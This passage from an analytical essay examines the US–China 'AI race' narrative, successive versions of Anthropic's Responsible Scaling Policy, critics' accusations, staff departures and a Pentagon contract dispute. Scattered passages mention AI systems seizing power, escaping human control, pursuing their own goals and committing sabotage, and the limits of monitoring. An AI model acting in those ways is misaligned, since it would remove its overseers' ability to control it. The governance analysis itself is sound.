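Companies have used the argument to resist regulation and to ask for money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces its use against regulation to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars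 in public money to compete. One official concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

Dario Amodei accepts part of the argument. In his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, he wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. Amodei thinks American companies can accept a slowdown if the government holds China back. His plan keeps restraint admissible, but it gives Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as a way of keeping China behind.

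### What China is trying to do

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, disputes the premise that China is trying to win. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China is pursuing long-term development.

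One of his co-authors sets out the evidence in Transformer. China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries. The five-year plan China released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably require.

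This evidence counts strongly against a secret Chinese Manhattan Project but less strongly against Chinese ambition in AI. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's choices may also reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so betting everything on ever-larger models would make little sense for them. If limited resources are the main reason, more chips could change China's strategy even if its beliefs stayed the same.

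China can also compete hard without believing that the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by the Russian technology site iXBT, says that Beijing expects Chinese industry to catch up quickly even if the United States reaches AGI first, as it did with smartphones and electric cars. This belief makes speed less urgent for China, since coming second would not be a disaster. But it also weakens the case for a pause, because people who doubt that AGI would bring lasting dominance are less likely to give up growth to prevent a race for it.

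### What China says about pausing

China's foreign ministry has responded to the calls for a slowdown but has not directly addressed a joint pause. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The next day Mixnews, a Russian-language news site in Latvia, cited NBC News in reporting a firmer position from the ministry, that countries should not hold back technological progress and should work together on the risks instead.

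Other officials and state media focused on who was making the proposal. An editorial in the state-owned China Daily called the slowdown "self-serving" and complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*). The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that some countries were restricting access to advanced technology in the name of national security (The Insider, a Russian outlet summarising The Washington Post). Both objected to a slowdown that comes with chip controls and rules written by American companies, which leaves open how Beijing would respond to an offer without either.

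Chinese officials do take some of the same dangers seriously. On the day of Guo's first statement, a state standards body published an updated safety framework in which it described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", where AI systems help to build better ones, and called for vigilance about whether the technology might develop beyond human control. After the September summit, the foreign ministry said that it respected the American term "superintelligence" and would look for common ground, according to China Radio International. But Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that in December Chinese AI experts again rejected calls to slow down and argued for safety work alongside innovation, though they were not speaking for the government.

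Bessent therefore has good evidence if he means that China will not stop by itself. He has much less evidence that China would refuse to stop if the United States verifiably stopped too, since Washington has not offered to do so. The ministry's reported opposition to holding back progress suggests that China might well refuse. Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day as Guo's first statement, so Chinese officials who considered a joint pause could just as fairly say that the Americans would not stop.

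### How long a lead lasts

The usual reply to critics of racing is that China is close behind. An April 2026 estimate in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek's latest model three to six months behind its American equivalent. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and they cost much less than American models that are only slightly better. A year-long American pause would probably erase the lead, and customers could switch long before it ended.

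The same closeness makes it harder to believe that a lead is decisive. *The Great AI Game* describes a persistent pattern in which open models catch up with the leading ones within months. If this continues, neither country can keep an advantage for long. Supporters of racing can reply that the pattern will break when AI takes over AI research, or when leading companies stop releasing their best models. Nobody can yet rule that out, but the record of close competition does not support it.

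An American pause would also slow Chinese companies to the extent that they train their models on the outputs of American ones, because they would have no newer American models to copy. Bessent told Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models" in this way, and he described this as stealing. US agencies have accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of collecting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models. Chinese companies could still make progress through their own research, so a pause would shrink the American lead, but more slowly than a comparison of release dates implies.

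Governments have military reasons to compete over AI even if it would not let any country dominate the world. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder the sources of military power. According to the Kroc Institute, the Pentagon announced a strategy in January 2026 to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". A government could reasonably fear years of inferiority in drones or cyberattacks even if its nuclear weapons remained safe. But this fear is a stronger reason to put AI to military use than to build ever more general models as fast as possible. Armed forces could still use existing models during a pause on the largest training runs, although the pause would limit them if the most useful military systems turned out to need the newest models.

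Military superiority would also have to be overwhelming to decide a conflict between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers they cite think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. If either view is right, a country that lost the lead would be harmed but could recover.

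### Whether an agreement could bind China

The difficulty of verification is the strongest support for the race assumption, and opponents of racing acknowledge it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring a moratorium requires. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not count as they count missiles. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such agreements. They point out that states are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power, which is also a reason to expect them to cheat.

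These are good reasons to doubt that a permanent ban would hold, but weaker reasons to doubt that a pause of a year or two would, because the largest training runs would still need large data centres during that time. As the two-lab game showed, monitoring can deter cheating even when it misses many cheats. Estimating how many it would catch takes engineering and intelligence work, and a government that has already decided that China can't be bound has little reason to fund that work.

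Some cooperation requires no verification. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. Sharing them would make a race less dangerous without slowing it, so even a government that believes its rivals will not stop could agree to it.

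### Whether racing serves the racer

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) provisionally grant that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that other countries are racing. They argue that racing would still be against a country's own interest because it raises the risk of several separate catastrophes. For example, badly designed AI might seize power, or whoever controlled AGI might use it to rule everyone else.

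They also warn of preventive war. If a lead is decisive, a country about to lose has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. The premise that makes winning look essential therefore also makes trying to win more dangerous. A supporter of racing could argue that nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, but this is awkward for anyone who expects AI to make nuclear deterrents useless.

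Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a better reply from supporters, which concerns safety research. Researchers may need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, before they can learn how to control them. If so, slowing development would also slow safety work. This is a serious objection to stopping early, when there is little to study, but it is less persuasive once researchers have capable models that they don't yet know how to control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

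The paper's main concession is that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race. It calls such certainty implausible and adds that a country can influence what its opponent does. The rest of the argument will probably not persuade readers who are as sure about China as Bessent is, unless they also think the winner would lose control.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects to the common inference that moving fast must be a good strategy because everyone is doing it. She imagines champions playing chess aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but it is a bad strategy. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Each city can learn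 very little about what is in its own horse from how the other cities behave.

Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination. If rivals are hurrying because they misjudge their interests, someone might persuade them to stop. If hurrying is their best move, persuasion will fail unless someone changes their incentives. Grace does not show which is true, or claim to.

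### How the belief makes itself true

If two labs expect each other to race, both will race, confirming what each expected. Between countries, policy also reinforces the belief. American officials who think that China is racing restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back and respond by developing their own processors. Americans then cite those processors as evidence that China is determined to win. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the exchange a "snowball effect" and warns that China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

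The belief also weakens the people in each country who might argue for restraint. In July 2025, the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance at the start of a plan it published while experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reported that one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China advocating safety guardrails. In the United States, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed cooperation with two Chinese scientists. Once proposing restraint becomes politically risky, fewer people propose it, and an unpopular option may stop coming up.

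Researchers identified this danger as early as 2018, when *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh) assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. It listed corner-cutting on safety among the narrative's risks. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argued that us-versus-them language wins government support at home but gives China an incentive to join a race. Rendall and colleagues agree, and compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. For those cases they cite a later work by Jack Snyder, who wrote the RAND report on Soviet strategy.

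A supporter of racing can accept all of this and still think that racing is the best policy. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that such a person has to show that racing remains America's best option even after rivals react to it. Statements like Bessent's don't show this, because they treat China's behaviour as fixed.

The rivalry does not come only from this belief, however. China announced its goal of AI leadership five years before the United States imposed its broad chip controls in October 2022. The United States has also not always acted as though it were in a race for survival, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some powerful chips to China. The feedback has probably made both countries more suspicious and China more self-reliant. It is harder to tell whether it has led either country to train larger models sooner, because commercial competition would have the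 same effect.

### A belief or a reading of the facts

The belief that AI is a race seems to rest on more than judgments about AI's capabilities, because it persisted in the US government when those judgments changed. The Biden administration came to fear that AGI was near and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, so it restricted China's access to chips. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI lead, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. By that definition, a lead is a large market share, which a country can lose and win back. Yet the administration continued to describe AI as a race that America had to win, and to treat regulation as a way of losing it.

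When people still hold a conclusion after its main premise is gone, it looks more like a shared assumption than an inference, though it could also be a useful slogan. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." This fits Bradley Klein's view of strategic language. Lobbyists need not believe the argument, but by repeating it they can still teach it to officials who do.

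Capabilities explain other parts of the record better. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States could hold talks with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A capability-based account predicts this, since a leader can be more accommodating. The account also explains, without appealing to any special culture, why a long unilateral pause has so few supporters in government, since a rival a few months behind would overtake a country that stopped for a year.

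Culture becomes the better explanation when officials use the sound judgement that China won't pause to reject restraint that it doesn't rule out. That judgement is a reason not to stop alone for a long time, but it doesn't justify refusing a conditional pause, which would end if China carried on, or a delay shorter than the American lead. An official whose position depended on China's capabilities would want to know how long the lead was and how much of it safety work would use up. If the lead grew to two years and the government still refused to use a month of it for safety work, the size of China's threat could hardly be the reason.

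## How company rules and routines settle choices in advance

A company about to train a new model rarely debates from scratch whether to train it. Written procedures, past exceptions and the outlook of its staff have already narrowed the choice. Scholars worked out how this happens by studying governments and NASA. The evidence that it also happens in AI companies is uneven. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, with a log of the changes.

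### Procedures supply the menu

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers asked whether aircraft could destroy the Soviet missiles in Cuba with little other damage. The Air Force replied with a plan it had already prepared for an invasion. That plan needed hundreds of sorties and also hit airfields, depots and artillery. The narrow strike lost its appeal, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Civilian experts who reviewed the option the following week thought a narrow strike could work.

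The political scientist Graham Allison used this episode in *Essence of Decision* (1971) to argue that leaders choose from options that organisations have prepared in advance. Thousands of people can act together only by following standard procedures, so at short notice an organisation can offer few options that it has not rehearsed. Stephen Krasner objected in "Are Bureaucracies Important?" (1972) that presidents appoint the heads of agencies and can overrule them, so blaming procedures lets leaders escape responsibility. His objection is even stronger for an AI company, where the executives who propose the safety rules also decide whether to train.

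The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, included pausing training as an option. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratories' biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Staff would test a model for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever its effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning slightly before a model reached the level that worried the company. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, staff had to stop training and analyse the risk. If it was a false alarm, they could resume once they had written better tests and updated the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait for the safeguards. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down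 access to the model and senior staff would consider deleting it.

Under this procedure, nobody had to propose a pause on their own authority. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep using existing models.

There is good evidence that the policy determined which safeguards Anthropic built. The second version required staff to treat a model as dangerous unless they could show that it was well short of a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to some models, and it says it did so as a precaution where it was uncertain whether a model had crossed a threshold. The rule settled a doubtful case in advance, much as Allison would expect. But the company could add those protections at reasonable cost, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the rule could have forced a long and expensive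 stop.

### How rivals entered the rule

The 2023 policy gave competitors' behaviour almost no weight. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state's reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI would help to prevent. Even then, it would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public. A footnote said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

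The second version, from October 2024, still required a pause. If a model in pretraining reached capabilities that called for better security than the company had, training would stop until the security was ready. But a new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The earlier version had required a bad actor and an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic now reasoned that its own models would add little to the total danger in such a case, an argument it had rejected a year earlier. In return for lowering its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

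GovAI points out that this exception made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers still thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved the reasoning about rivals from a footnote to the introduction.

| Version | When Anthropic committed to pause or delay | How rivals' conduct mattered |
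|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its models outgrew its safeguards | Only a reckless bad actor threatening imminent catastrophe could loosen the rule |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever a model in training needed security that was not ready | Any developer posing a serious risk without equivalent safeguards could loosen the rule |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safeguards that it lacked | Rivals' conduct decides whether the commitment applies |
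| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | As in 3.0, with an added statement that it may also pause in other cases | As in 3.0 |

### Plans for one company and advice for all

The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. For AI that can dramatically speed up research, the industry-wide recommendations describe a standard of safety, while Anthropic's own commitments are mostly efforts. The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even hackers backed by a major state could not use or steal their models to cause catastrophe. They should make the same argument about their own malicious employees, with controls that bind even the chief executive, and show that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse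 all critical development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically, improve its search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and publish the results.

Appendix A of the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first is the promise to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead. The second applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a comparable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. The third applies if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay its work.

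The promise to match careful competitors resembles the conditional pause in the two-lab game, but it requires strong evidence about every company at the frontier and no longer applies if even one of them is careless. None of the three requires a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, although the policy's introduction describes that situation as likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI describes the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals lagged. It now begins with weaker requirements and adds to them if rivals do well or it has a clear lead. Both approaches could produce the same decision if the company always knew what its rivals were doing. According to the appendix, it often will not know. The weaker requirement then stays in force, whereas under the old policy the stricter one did.

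Later versions changed less. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may pause in cases Appendix A does not cover, and the company now says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A pause therefore remains admissible in those cases, but someone has to argue for it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

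### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic presents its change of mind as a response to a collective-action problem, in which the danger to society comes from all developers' models together and no company can prevent it alone. A developer that stopped alone would leave careless rivals to set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research and benefit the public, which could leave the world less safe.

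The argument depends on two further premises. First, the company that pauses must be more careful than those that overtake it, because otherwise its decline would do the public little harm. Second, the pause must last long enough for the company to lose its place at the frontier, and a few weeks would probably not be enough. The cost of stopping was already known, since the 2023 policy included a promise to budget for it.

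Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests produced a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear when more powerful models arrived. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND calls its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have gone against the policy's purpose.

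Another justification is that the old rule discouraged honesty about danger. As GovAI recounts it, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is plausible where the tests are ambiguous and the people who interpret them work for the company that would have to stop. The incentive did not always prevent action, since Anthropic switched to stricter protections as a precaution in 2025, although a pause would have cost far more.

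GovAI compares three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which the company believed would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and relied on the exception for rivals, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and published more about its risks. GovAI prefers the third option because it considers honesty about constraints better than a promise the company won't keep.

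The comparison is a persuasive argument against an open-ended promise to pause, but it doesn't consider a pause of fixed length. GovAI values a pause because it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act. A commitment to stop for, say, three months would have preserved much of that value while limiting the company's losses. GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will have the same effect. It also worries that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs, and argues that a company which blames collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic did call for a pause mechanism in June 2026.

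### Small exceptions and moving thresholds

Rules can also loosen gradually. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in these joints after earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. They analysed the damage and judged that a margin of safety remained, so flights continued, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable.

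The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned against flying in the cold, but could not support the warning with the kind of data NASA's procedures required.

Anthropic has taken some similar steps. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that other tests had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy extended the three-month testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. The company had sensible reasons, since rushed tests are often bad and nobody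 knew how to measure the buffer, but the changes also brought the rules closer to its existing practice.

The thresholds for AI research have moved more. Until February 2026, one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to describe the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced those risks. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and left only a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In July the company specified that AI's contribution would not count if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

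These changes resemble Vaughan's case in form but are still only an analogy. NASA's engineers were explaining away physical damage, but no public record shows Anthropic's staff treating a warning as normal because the last one had done no harm. The company publishes its revisions and lapses, and it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had decided the threshold did not require one. Some revisions, such as the Trust's new powers, made the policy stricter. Minutes or internal messages from the weeks when staff were interpreting borderline tests would be much better evidence than the published versions of the policy.

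### Declaring the threshold met

In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing, made before its public share sale, that it had met the higher threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes.

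A doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. In the policy's example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, so a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. In August Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from the report's figures. In the example, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one, and current measurements probably cannot detect the difference. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

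Under the 2023 rule, reaching a new level without its safeguards would have stopped training. The 2026 rule required much less, and part of it was already under way. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. On 6 October it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, at least those against biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In the filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting on the earlier filing of 2 November, adds that Anthropic was considering a change to its policy to keep humans in control of how it develops models.

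The declaration could matter more later, because an outside expert must review a risk report if it covers a model that crosses the threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead could also apply, since it covers models that the company will "imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes such evidence unlikely. The policy therefore seems to have permitted, but not required, the six-week delay that he announced on 30 November.

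The timing fits the claim that the old rule discouraged declarations, because Anthropic declared a threshold met once doing so carried little burden. But the timing could also reflect improvements in its models since February, or the risk that, as a company selling shares, it could be sued for leaving important facts out of its prospectus. Zinner points out that the public cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic withheld some of them, saying they could help other developers move faster.

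### The charge of broken promises

Semafor reported that a member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when the company would prefer to go on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Because Anthropic can alter it at any time, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement. He adds that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is by its own account doing too little.

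The accusation reached a wider public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, through the MisAnthropic Statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It also accuses the company of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its interests. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, and that the company's filing described Claude's help in building its successors to investors as a "virtuous cycle".

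More than 1,000 people have signed, including Nobel laureates, but they do not agree on a remedy. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) names among them Beff Jezos, a leading figure in the movement to speed up AI, who is unlikely to want the pause commitment back. The signatures therefore show widespread distrust of Anthropic's reputation for safety but are weak evidence of support for restraint.

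Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Its main defence against the charge that it abandoned its pledges is still the explanation it published in February. That explanation and the statement address partly different questions. In the statement, critics judge the company against a standard of safety, whereas Anthropic argues that the world would be worse off if it fell behind. Both could be right, and the policy allows for this. Under it, Anthropic is supposed to say so when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. The successive versions of the policy support the critics on the narrower question of whether the company weakened its promise to pause.

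### Who stays and who leaves

The people who apply a rule also affect what it allows. In "The People Make the Place" (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people join organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who fit, and those who don't fit leave, so the staff become more alike over time. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) adds that the members who care most about a decline in quality may be the first to leave, taking their criticism with them. If both are right, a company could stop considering a pause without anyone forbidding it.

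According to Mint, Amodei left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. He and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. Their departure moved some of the people most worried about safety from OpenAI to Anthropic, but Anthropic still joined the race to develop AI.

On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the company because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly backed him. Axios reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no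 plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

In the exchange, Hubinger, a senior employee, could say in public that Anthropic's work might kill everyone. This is evidence against the idea that the company selects people who think AI is safe or silences those who don't. Coxon also saw the danger but thought it was a reason to leave, while Hubinger still thought well of the company's efforts. If resignations regularly follow this pattern, those who remain will agree that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic should keep building it, and a proposal to stop will have fewer supporters at each meeting. But one resignation cannot establish a pattern, and Coxon's departure probably drew more attention to his view than he could have won for it inside the company.

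A similar pressure may operate outside the company. The Center for AI Safety says in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic's leaders built most of the AI safety field and are roughly its only funders, so researchers hold back criticism for fear of losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which could increase this dependence. However, the Center is campaigning against the company, and many people were willing to criticise Anthropic openly by signing the Center's own statement, although signatories with careers elsewhere risk little by doing so.

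Hiring and promotion may matter more than resignations, but there is less public evidence about them. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and does not use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These rules make dissent less risky, but they don't show whether applicants who favour a pause get hired, or whether employees who argue for one are promoted to positions where they can decide when to train models.

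## How governments limit companies' choices and their own

Anthropic's executives could rewrite their own promise to pause, but they have much less control over limits set by a government. A government can make an option illegal, costly or illegitimate. An illegal option is no longer feasible, while a costly one remains feasible but costs the company more, through a fine or a lost contract, for example. Illegality and cost can both stop a company that sees nothing wrong with the option, so a capability-based account explains them easily. Illegitimacy depends on what people in an industry think a responsible company may propose, and it is the only one of the three that is cultural in the strict sense.

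Laws and penalties can still shape a culture over time. In "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field become alike because governments press them to, because they copy one another when unsure what to do, and because their staff share professional training. A company that sees a competitor lose a contract over a clause may leave that clause out of its own drafts, and a few years later its lawyers may not know that anyone ever asked for such a clause.

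Penalties can also weaken a norm. When several day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fine ended (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, "A Fine Is a Price", 2000). The parents seem to have started treating lateness as a service they could buy.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In 2026, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) imposed costs on Anthropic, publicly condemned it and threatened it with legal compulsion. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

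These limits existed only in the contract, as Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. For a long time the Pentagon had no complaint about the terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

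That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. According to Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the order was part of a push to outpace China and stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon had changed its policy for a reason close to the race assumption, making restrictions it had accepted six months earlier inadmissible.

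Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Anthropic was too dangerous to use, while compulsion implied that the government needed it.

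Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed in early March under two statutes.

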